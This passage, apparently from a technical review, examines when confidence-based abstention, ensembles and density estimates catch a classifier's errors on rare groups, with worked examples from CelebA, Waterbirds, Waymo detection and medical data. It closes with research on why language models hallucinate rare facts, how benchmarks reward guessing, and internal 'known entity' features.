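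A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Without abstention, the classifier's accuracy on the group is 84%, and a threshold of 1 raises it to 96% on the examples it still answers. In another group with the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%.

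Their main theorem generalizes this example. It covers margin distributions that are symmetric about their mean and "left-log-concave", meaning the logarithm of F is concave below the mean. Bell curves, uniform distributions and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves all qualify. For any such distribution, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the classifier gets at least half of the inputs right when it answers all of them, and never raises accuracy if it gets fewer than half right.

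The proof compares how fast the right and wrong answers disappear. If the mean is μ, symmetry makes the share of right answers 1 − F(τ) equal to F(2μ − τ), so the ratio of right to wrong answers is

F(2μ − τ) / F(−τ).

Raising τ moves both points to the left by the same amount. Log-concavity means that F shrinks by a larger proportion the further left it already is. If μ is positive, −τ is the point further left, so wrong answers disappear faster and accuracy rises. If μ is negative, the positions are reversed and right answers disappear faster. (A short extra step covers low thresholds, where one of the points lies above the mean.)

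The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy was below 50% before any abstention. It does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device. The worst groups there began above 50%, but their margins had a longer tail on the side of confident errors, and accuracy rose and then fell as abstention increased. The invented rare scans, whose accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, would need a similarly skewed distribution. An accuracy above 50% therefore does not guarantee that abstention will help a group.

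### When a group falls behind

A group can gain from abstention and still fall further behind the others. Jones and colleagues derive a condition that a classifier must meet to do at least as well as the group-agnostic reference for its worst group at every threshold. It applies when all the accuracies involved are above 50%. The first predictions to go as the threshold rises are those with margins near zero, so the condition concerns the density f of margins at zero,

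f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ (error rate of others) / (error rate of worst group).

With error rates of 4% on the common scans and 40% on the rare ones, the right-hand side is 0.1, so margins near zero would have to be at least ten times as common among the rare scans as among the others. The larger the initial gap in accuracy, the more the classifier would have to abstain on the rare group to match the reference. If the two groups have log-concave margin distributions of the same shape, with the worst group's shifted towards errors, the classifier does no better than the reference at any threshold. The margins on CheXpert-device looked roughly like this.

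These results suggest reducing the accuracy gap between groups before adding abstention. Jones and colleagues trained new networks with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the highest average loss of any group. The groups then had similar accuracies and similar margin distributions. On all five datasets, accuracy on the worst group rose steadily as the classifier abstained more, at a rate close to the group-agnostic reference. Accuracy on the other groups generally rose too. It fell for two groups in MultiNLI, but only when the classifier answered fewer than 1% of their members, and 17 of the 20 most confident examples the researchers inspected there had wrong labels. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which other methods try to avoid.

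### Finding the group from the errors

If confidence is a poor guide to a group's errors, a second model might learn to find them. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) ran a trained classifier on held-out labelled images and recorded its mistakes. For each class, they trained a linear classifier to separate the mistakes from the correct predictions. The linear classifiers are simple loss predictors, similar in spirit to DEUP.

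They gave it features from CLIP instead of the original network. If the network has memorized the few older women in its training set, its features for them may be very different from its features for older women it wasn't trained on, which makes a consistent pattern harder to find. CLIP's features don't depend on that training set.

In one test, a network was trained to classify CelebA faces as old or young, using data chosen so that most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the whole dataset but 89% of the images that the error classifier flagged. The network's own confidence identified these groups less consistently.

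Jain and colleagues also ran a test with no misleading cue. They used CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 broad categories of five each, and removed most of the training images of one class in each category, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The error classifier again found the depleted class more reliably than confidence did. CLIP also represents text, so they looked for the caption that best matched the direction of the errors. For 80% of the categories, the best match was the name of the depleted class.

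A simple linear rule can only detect mistakes through features that many of them share, which probably explains why it finds groups better than confidence does. But these tests measure whether the flagged images belong to the hard group, and a system that deferred all of them would also defer the group members that the network gets right. Like other loss predictors, the rule also needs enough held-out mistakes. On CIFAR-10, where a standard network was 93% accurate, Jain and colleagues switched to a weaker network because the original made so few errors.

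*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) measures how sensitive a fully trained network is to perturbations and flags the training examples it classifies least stably. On Waterbirds, it flagged about 70% of the examples in the two minority groups and 3.5% to 7.3% of those in the majority groups. The majority groups are so much larger that they still accounted for 293 of the 462 flagged examples. The result suggests that the network's correct answers on minority-group examples are less stable than its other answers, as the memorization account would predict.

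### Vision-language models

Newer models learn from millions of captioned pictures and can classify images without any training on the task. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and Google's SigLIP. Each model compares a picture with a short text for every class. For Waterbirds, the researchers tried texts with just "waterbird" and "landbird", and texts with the names of 200 species, which they then sorted into the two classes. They also used NICO++, which has pictures of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as in water or in dim light. The score is the gap between the two highest logits. The table shows how the highest error rate in any group changed when target coverage fell from 90% to 70%.

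| Test | OpenAI CLIP | LAION CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two class names | 57.2% → 60.8% | 73.0% → 78.6% | 51.2% → 52.7% |
| Waterbirds, species names | 30.6% → 24.0% | 30.0% → 21.4% | 6.7% → 3.5% |
| NICO++ | 18.0% → 6.6% | 14.9% → 5.3% | 6.6% → 1.4% |

Abstention raised the worst group's error rate in the three cases where it was already above 50% and lowered it in the other six. This matches Jones and colleagues' theorem, although the real margins might not satisfy its conditions. With the same model and the same pictures, the worst group's error rate can be above or below 50% depending on the words used for the classes.

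The models abstained more often on some groups than on others. When OpenAI's CLIP used species names and answered about 80% of all pictures, it answered only 67% of those in one group. Even so, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the group-agnostic reference. The worst group did clearly worse than the reference in five of the six combinations of model and wording on Waterbirds, but in none on NICO++.

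Sahoo and colleagues also pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. With species names, switching between land and water changed the score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. Confidence therefore depends partly on whether the bird matches its surroundings. Using the largest logit as the score made coverage more even across the Waterbirds groups, but more of the answers were wrong overall. On NICO++ it raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 percentage points.

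### Classifiers that do defer rare cases

Some recent results are more favourable to confidence. In *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify diatoms, microscopic algae that biologists use to monitor water quality. Their dataset has 759 species or other taxa, hundreds of them with fewer than ten images. With a threshold of 0.934 on the rescaled confidence, the network classified 66.2% of the test images and consistently passed rare taxa to an expert. Its macro-F1, an average accuracy score in which every taxon counts equally, rose from 90.35% on all images to 99.01% on those it classified.

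The results probably differ from those on CelebA because the labels divide the data differently. Each rare diatom has its own class, and a network trained on few examples of a class will seldom assign an image to it with confidence. In CelebA, blond men share a class with many more blond women, and men who are not blond far outnumber blond men, so many training examples link being male to the wrong label.

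A classifier may defer too few cases from rare classes even when it defers them more often than other cases. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested rules for deferring cases when errors on a few rare classes are especially dangerous. With entropy as the score and 80% coverage, the system deferred 42.1% of the cases from those classes, about twice the overall rate, but answered the other 57.9%. A score based only on uncertainty about the dangerous classes missed fewer of their cases than a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty did, but reduced overall errors slightly less than entropy did.

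These findings fit with those of Jones and colleagues once we separate how often a classifier abstains on a group from how well it chooses which cases to abstain on. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which reviews work on abstention and discrimination, describes predictive uncertainty as concentrated in under-represented groups and warns that abstention can widen the gaps in accuracy. In the invented example, the classifier abstains on half of the rare scans and only 18% of the common ones, but still answers most of the rare scans it gets wrong. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found a related trade-off with tables of personal data. Abstaining on uncertain cases raised a random forest's accuracy at predicting income from 78% to 83%, but reduced fairness between demographic groups.

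### Which rare groups do these datasets represent?

Blond men, waterbirds on land and effusions without a chest tube are all exceptions to a strong cue researchers already knew about. In some cases they created or strengthened the cue. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and Jones and colleagues selected X-rays so that the support device matched the diagnosis in 90% of the training examples. The experiments show that abstention can fail such groups, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens in practice.

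The groups also depend on the true label, which makes confidence look worse than it would to a user. A doctor can see that a patient has no chest tube, but can't place the patient in the group with fluid and no tube before making the diagnosis. In the made-up effusion example, the classifier's more confident answers are more accurate among all patients without a tube, but less accurate among those who turn out to have fluid. Accuracy can therefore fall as confidence rises within such a group, even if confidence matches the error rate across images the classifier can't distinguish. On CelebA, however, the blond hair is usually visible in the photographs, so most of the error is excess risk that better features would remove.

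Groups that are hard only because they are rare in the training set have been studied less. Jain and colleagues tested depleted classes, which are of this kind, but did not measure accuracy after abstention. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied the extreme case, in which a known category contains subtypes that are missing from training. On most of their datasets, accuracy was 29 to 40 percentage points lower on the missing subtypes than on familiar ones, while average confidence was only 7 to 16 points lower. The AUROC for failure detection also fell by 0.15 to 0.18. When they blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar images until accuracy fell by the same amount, confidence fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the missing subtypes. Confidence apparently responds more to image corruption than to unfamiliar subtypes. Starting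 from a pretrained network reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. A few training examples of each subtype might help more, or the network might just memorize them.

Results could differ again for a group whose members look ambiguous even to experts, because a classifier that has learned to recognize the ambiguity should be less confident about them. Abstaining would then remove many of its errors. None of the five datasets defines its groups by how much experts disagree.

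## Do ensembles and density estimates pick out rare objects?

Ensembles and density estimates often pick out rare objects. In recordings from self-driving cars, both methods found unusual vehicles far more often than random selection did, and the detector performed worst on the objects that a density estimate scored as rarest. These vehicles seem to be hard mainly because the training data contains few like them, whereas blond men and waterbirds on land are hard because a misleading cue produces confident errors. But both methods miss some rare, hard groups. The members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake, which leaves no disagreement to detect, and a density estimate can't separate a hard group whose features resemble those of other examples. Density estimates also flag rare inputs that the model handles well.

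### Unusual vehicles on the road

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, studied a detector from the self-driving company Waymo that draws boxes around vehicles in laser scans. All the objects are labeled "vehicle", but some are of rare kinds, such as flatbed trailers and construction vehicles. Without a full list of these kinds, nobody can count the training examples of each.

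Jiang and colleagues trained five detectors that differed only in their starting weights. Each detector gives an object a confidence score, or 0 if it misses the object, and disagreement is measured as the variance of the five scores. The variance is 0 if all five scores are 0.9, and about 0.16 if they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0.

Detectors may disagree about an ordinary car just because it is far away or partly hidden, so few laser pulses hit it. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried adding a filter that keeps only objects with more than 200 laser points that are less than 50 metres away.

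Their density estimate uses the detector's own features for each box, compressed to ten numbers. They fitted a normalizing flow to these, which is a neural network that computes an invertible function f from the features to a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of an object with features x is then given by

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|, with z = f(x),

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For example, suppose there is only one feature and f halves it. An object at x = 4 goes to z = 2, where the height of the standard bell curve is 0.054. Since f packs the data twice as tightly, the density at x is half of that, or 0.027. The rarity score is −log p(x), which is 3.6 here. Density models fitted to raw pixels can fail badly, as with the house numbers that got higher densities than animals and vehicles. Jiang and colleagues avoid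 this by using features, which reflect what an object is more than how neighbouring pixels vary together.

They trained a detector on 10% of the recordings and treated the rest as unlabelled. They then used each method to choose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of the total, from the unlabelled recordings. A track is one object followed over time. To check for rarity, they counted vehicles more than 7 metres long, wide or high, which make up less than 4% of all vehicle boxes.

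| How the tracks were chosen | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.60% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.72% |
| Ensemble disagreement with the filter | 24.61% |
| Density | 30.60% |
| Density with the filter | 31.86% |

Selecting objects by ensemble disagreement alone turned up large vehicles about five times as often as chance. Adding the filter nearly doubled their share, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about distant or sparsely scanned objects. The filter made little difference when objects were selected by the density estimate.

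Large vehicles are a favourable test for density, though. A network that learns to draw boxes has to represent an object's size, so its features are bound to reflect it. A rare kind of vehicle that differs in some other way might have much less distinctive features, like the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats.

The density estimate also tracked the detector's performance. Jiang and colleagues ranked labelled objects by estimated density and measured recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, in each 2% of the ranking. For every detector they tried, recall fell as rarity increased. They also measured average precision, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct. Even for a detector trained on all the labels, it was 0.178 on the rarest 5% of vehicles and 0.730 on vehicles overall. For pedestrians, it was 0.111 and 0.757. Labelling mistakes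 may explain a little of this gap, because some of the rarest "vehicles" were mislabelled objects, apparently including traffic cones, which a good detector should not report as vehicles.

### Rare, hard, or both

Jiang and colleagues say that "rare" corresponds to epistemic uncertainty and "hard" to aleatoric uncertainty. On their account, a detector fails on flatbed trailers because its training data contain too few of them, and on distant cars because the few laser points on each one don't contain enough information.

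Their experiments with extra labels give this distinction some support. When they used the true labels to choose tracks on which the detector was wrong or unsure, they got mostly difficult objects, and training on these did not help much, whereas choosing rare tracks helped a lot. When people labelled 3% of the remaining tracks and a stronger model labelled the others, average precision on large vehicles rose from 0.436 to 0.571, compared with 0.602 for a detector trained entirely on human labels.

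But an object can be both rare and hard, as the invented error rates below show.

| Vehicle | Share the detector misses | Share the best possible detector would miss | Error that more data could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby car | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Distant car | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Nearby flatbed trailer | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Distant flatbed trailer | 70% | 45% | 25 points |

The distant trailer has the highest error rate, and more examples could cut that rate by over a third. The filter would still discard this trailer because it is too far away. That may suit a team choosing what to label, but deciding whether a car should slow down requires knowing that the detector misses 70% of such trailers.

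### When ensemble members share a mistake

Some substitutes for an ensemble use fewer computing resources, but their members hardly ever disagree, so disagreement can't reveal the mistakes they share. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examines a method whose members share most of their weights. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the method's four members almost never disagreed, whether the images were in-domain, altered or OOD, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially.

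Networks trained separately can still make some of the same mistakes. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) gave each image in CIFAR-10 and three similar datasets a "confusion score", which is the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction, averaged again over the course of training. Convolutional networks made few errors on images with low scores and many on images with high scores, so the ensemble's uncertainty was a good guide to error overall. The exceptions were low-score images that most members got wrong in the same way, such as planes over the sea classified as ships and dogs with pointed ears classified as cats. Some other low-score images counted as errors only because the dataset mislabelled them, such as cars labelled "truck".

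Ensembling can lower accuracy on the hardest inputs. In another test, Şimşek and colleagues trained 70 small networks and classed an image as hard if fewer than a third of them classified it correctly. By this definition, 18.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images were hard. Combining networks raised accuracy on the whole test set but lowered it on the hard images, because most networks got those images wrong and outvoted the rest.

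Suppose five classifiers choose between two classes by majority vote, and their errors are independent. The vote is right 94% of the time if each classifier is right 80% of the time, but only 16% of the time if each is right 30% of the time. The CIFAR-10 result follows partly from how hard images were defined, since an image counted as hard only if most networks got it wrong. Even so, for any rare group on which accuracy is below 50%, such as the blond men in CelebA, an ensemble could make results worse while improving the average.

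Language models can share mistakes as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### A larger ensemble may not help

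Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, use a simple model to show how disagreement can become a better sign of unfamiliarity and a worse sign of error at the same time. The true label y is either +1 or −1, and member m of the ensemble computes the logit

aₘ = yμ + u + εₘ.

Here μ is the strength of the evidence for the right label, u is an error that all members share, and εₘ is member m's own error. The members' own errors have a standard deviation of τ₀ on ordinary inputs and a larger one, τ₁, on unfamiliar inputs. The spread of the members' logits therefore helps show whether an input is ordinary or unfamiliar.

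The ensemble's answer depends on the average logit, however. With M members, averaging divides the variance of their own errors by M but leaves the shared error as it was. Once M is large, nearly all the remaining mistakes come from u, which has no effect on the spread. Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, for a given average logit, knowing the spread can change the probability of error by at most

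0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M × s²),

where s is the standard deviation of u. If s is 0.5, τ₀ is 0.3 and τ₁ is 0.9, the limit is 0.22 for an ensemble of three and 0.013 for an ensemble of 50.

They also simulated a reviewer who can check 10% of an ensemble's predictions. In all 40 settings, choosing the predictions with the most disagreement caught fewer errors than choosing those with the highest entropy in the averaged prediction. The shortfall ranged from 13 to 65 percentage points. (The simulated ensembles averaged probabilities instead of logits, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.)

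No real detector was involved, and the model assumes that the shared error is as large on ordinary inputs as on unfamiliar ones, which may understate how well disagreement indicates error. If rare inputs increase both the shared error and the members' own errors, which seems plausible for the flatbed trailers, disagreement would still help identify errors in a large ensemble, though not for a group that increases only the shared error.

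### Hard cases that look easy

A density estimate can find a group only if the group's features differ from those of other inputs. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) reports medical cases where the features do not differ. Its method sorts patients by how a model behaves during training. At regular checkpoints, the method records the probability P that the model gives to the patient's true outcome, then averages both P and P × (1 − P) over the checkpoints. A patient is "easy" if P stays near 1 and "hard" if it stays near 0. The remaining patients are "ambiguous" and typically have a high average P × (1 − P). This average is 0.25 if P is always 0.5, but only about 0.05 if P is always 0.05.

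The hard patients were mostly people who were severely ill but survived, or mildly ill but died. When Seedat and colleagues arranged patients on a map so that similar ones were close together, the ambiguous patients formed clusters, but the hard ones lay among the easy ones. A density score based on these features would treat a hard patient and an easy neighbour alike. (The terms are confusing here, because Data-IQ's "ambiguous" patients are closer to what Jiang and colleagues call "hard".)

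These patients, like those with fluid but no chest tube, form a group only in hindsight, so low uncertainty about them may be justified. If 95 of 100 patients with the same medical records die, a 95% risk of death is the right estimate for all 100, including the five who survive.

If something missing from the records, such as a treatment, explains who survived, recording it could make the group identifiable. Seedat and colleagues found that adding informative features left fewer patients ambiguous and made more of them easy. Adding more patients could have the opposite effect, because it produced more pairs with similar features but different outcomes. These patients therefore require better measurements rather than the additional examples that would help with flatbed trailers.

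Uncertainty can also fail to track error within a group that can be identified in advance. In one example, Seedat and colleagues ranked patients by the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible settings of its weights. Across all patients, accuracy fell as they included more uncertain cases, as it should. Among the ambiguous patients, accuracy rose, so the network tended to be less accurate on cases where it was more certain.

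### Rare classes that look new

When a rare group has its own class, a detector may mistake its members for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Softmax confidence detected OOD images with an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.859 after training on balanced classes. With outlier exposure, the imbalance lowered AUROC from 0.967 to 0.899 and raised the share of OOD images accepted at the usual threshold from 14.6% to 34.8%.

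A likely reason is that the features of rare classes, such as horses and ships, overlapped heavily with those of OOD images, while the features of airplanes, the most common class, were well separated from them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network has low confidence in rare classes because it has seen so few examples of them, which makes them resemble OOD inputs. Standard remedies for unequal class sizes, such as giving rare classes more weight in training, helped little.

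This confusion is less of a problem if uncertainty is supposed to track error. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi et al., 2025) reports accuracy separately for the more common and the rarer half of the classes. With outlier exposure, accuracy on the unequal version of CIFAR-10 was 85% for the common half and 63% for the rare half. On a similar version of CIFAR-100, it was 61% and 18%. If a network classifies only 18% of the images from rare classes correctly, abstaining on them is usually the right decision, even though it counts as a mistake on an OOD benchmark.

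The distinction still matters to whoever acts on the warning. Udayangani and colleagues give the example of skin cancer detection, where a system should be able to tell a rare but known kind of lesion from an unknown one. A doctor might want to see both, but for different reasons.

The paper's own method reduces the confusion. It takes features from a network pretrained on a larger collection of images and links each image to others with similar features. A second network then combines information from the linked images. On the imbalanced CIFAR-10, the method accepted 10.6% of OOD images, compared with 34.7% for outlier exposure, and accuracy on the rarer classes rose to 89%. Pretraining or linking alone did little for OOD detection, so the improvement came from combining them. The problem remains severe at a larger scale, where the method still accepted 82% of OOD images on an imbalanced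 version of ImageNet. The method also links in-domain and OOD test images to each other, so the results might change for a system that receives images one at a time.

In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, Feng and Ge (2025) note that detectors trained on classes of unequal size confuse OOD inputs with common classes as well as rare ones. They treat the two problems separately.

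### Flagging minorities

Outlier detectors look for unusual cases, such as fraud, without using labels. *FairOD* (2020) warns that they can flag members of minority groups simply because those groups are small, and shows that a group's outlier scores rise as its share of the data shrinks. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) explains how this happens in detectors that learn to reconstruct typical inputs and flag those they reconstruct badly. A small group contributes little to the average training loss, so the detector learns to reconstruct it less well.

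How often a rare group is flagged depends on the detector. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same rate of true outliers, then deleted up to 80% of one group. An isolation forest, which scores points by how few random cuts it takes to separate them from the rest, flagged the smaller group far too often. A reconstruction-based detector did too, but less severely. The local outlier factor flagged the smaller group less often, because it compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. When a whole group is sparse, its members no longer stand out from each other, and the detector can miss true outliers among them.

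Results on face photographs are similarly mixed. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, tested two detectors on two datasets, with groups defined by 111 attributes such as age or wearing a hat. In over 70% of the results, the detector flagged people with and without the attribute at rates that differed by less than 20%. Under 2% of groups were treated unfairly in every test. One detector flagged people with beards 3.2 times as often as others on CelebA, but only 1.06 times as often on the other dataset.

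This can affect large groups too. All the detectors in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) were more likely to flag healthy tissue in older people than in younger ones, and in men than in women.

For a classifier that may abstain, the value of flagging rare groups depends on how many of them are hard. Suppose a density score flags ten rare kinds of X-ray, with 100 scans of each, and sending a scan to a doctor is a tenth as bad as an error. If the classifier errs on 40% of the scans of two kinds and 4% of the other scans, deferring all 1,000 prevents 112 errors, and the deferrals are as bad as 100 errors. Deferring only the two hard kinds would prevent 80 errors, and the deferrals would be as bad as 20. If only one of the ten kinds were hard, deferring them all would prevent 76 errors, and the hospital would do better to ignore the density score.

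## Do language models hesitate on rare facts?

For a language model, the closest thing to a rare X-ray is a fact that appears only once or a few times in its training text. A question about such a fact can still be in-domain because its wording is ordinary. "When was the mayor of our town born?" has the same form as "When was Einstein born?", and the training text contains many questions like both. Only the subject suggests that the answer may be hard. Models sometimes decline to answer such questions, but partly because they do not recognize a name. If they recognize the name but lack the fact, they may give a confident wrong answer.

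### Facts seen once

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, which gives it a probability distribution over text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining leads a model to produce plausible false statements, or hallucinations, even if every document it learns from is true.

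Their argument starts from the problem of classifying statements as valid or not. Half of the examples are true statements from the training distribution, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can act as the classifier, by counting a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

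where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ is a limited measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid with their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its training loss by scaling all those probabilities up or down together. A pretrained model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also generate false ones.

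They then apply this to facts that follow no pattern. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so that Einstein's birthday says nothing about anyone else's. They also assume that the training text contains only right answers and "I don't know", that there is one way to write each answer, and that later questions come from the same distribution. Let s be the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

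rate of generated errors ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The share s appears in the bound because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads ten statements about birthdays, of which five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about people who each come up only once. Those last two are 20% of the statements, which estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. The errors in the bound therefore come mainly from facts missing from the training text, and the share of facts stated once indicates how common those are. The model may well have memorized the facts it saw only once.

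Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Including the bound's other terms lowers this minimum. With 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, it is 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for a million, while for 10,000 the bound gives no guarantee. For large N the bound is nearly tight, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm with δ = 0 whose error rate is barely above s.

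A model that makes these errors need not be confident in them. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365. Any date it produces is then almost certainly wrong, and the low probability reflects that. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A reader would need to see more than one of these replies to tell that the model was guessing.

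Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier form of the bound from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). That form did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item from only the previous one, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so this slower rise in false statements is consistent with the bound.

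Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. In one model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40% but made calibration worse. In two of the others, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them. Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model more likely to generate the facts it has learned well. That reduces errors when the prompt doesn't specify a fact, but it would do little for a user who asks about a rare one.

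### Why guessing can pay

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and a system that answered only from a fixed database would never need to invent anything. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

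They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the expected score from guessing a birthday is about −8.97. This is Chow's rule with c = 0.1, since abstaining gives up one point relative to a right answer and a wrong answer gives up ten.

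The argument shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of the models' guessing is caused by the tests. Developers also have reasons to reward abstention, and some already include examples of it in post-training.

A model that is equally willing to guess on rare and common facts will mislead users more often on the rare ones. Suppose it guesses on half of the questions it can't answer correctly. If it gets 80 of 100 common facts right, it gives 10 wrong answers, so 11% of its answers are wrong. If it gets only 20 of 100 rare facts right, it gives 40 wrong answers, so 67% of its answers are wrong. To be as reliable on rare facts as on common ones, the model would have to guess far less often when it doesn't know a rare fact.

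### Recognizing a name

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default makes it reply that it lacks the information to answer. A "known entities" feature, a pattern of activity that appears when the model recognizes a name, suppresses this default. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name.

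To test this explanation, the researchers switched on the model's features for a known answer, or suppressed those for an unknown name, while it processed the question about Batkin. The model then fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess. The same failure can happen without intervention. If the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the feature for known entities may still suppress the default, and the model then makes up an answer. These are case studies, and Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they do not establish how many invented answers arise this way.

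Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in smaller models, using many more names. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and kept the features that best separated the two across all four categories.

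One of these features responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown names were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues next asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights lowered the rate sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The model already had these features before its chat training, so the training probably linked them to refusals rather than creating them.

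However, the signal depends on the name, so it can't reflect how the expected error varies between questions about the same person. A mayor's name might appear in 5,000 news articles, only one of which gives a date of birth. A model that recognizes the mayor could be right about the office and wrong about the birthday, and recognizing the name would not indicate which answer is more likely to be wrong. The definition of a known name has the same limit, since a model can get two facts about a person right and others wrong.

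Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish right from wrong answers on questions that a small Gemma chat model did not refuse. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732. In other text, it responded to mentions of undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model answered even though its activity beforehand contained some information about the coming error.

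### Confidence and popularity

If confidence followed expected error, it would fall as facts became rarer. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and several with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all weak by late-2026 standards. The questions were about who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. Ni and colleagues measured a name's popularity by the number of Wikipedia languages that cover it, and estimated how common a fact was by counting the Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject and the answer. A model's confidence was the average probability of the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer.

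The table gives the median number of such documents for the right answer, split by whether GPT-3.5 got the question right. The last row shows confidence in wrong answers, averaged over the models tested on each dataset.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, when GPT-3.5 was right | 9 | 17 | 3 |
| Documents, when GPT-3.5 was wrong | 5 | 7 | 1 |
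| Average confidence in wrong answers | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

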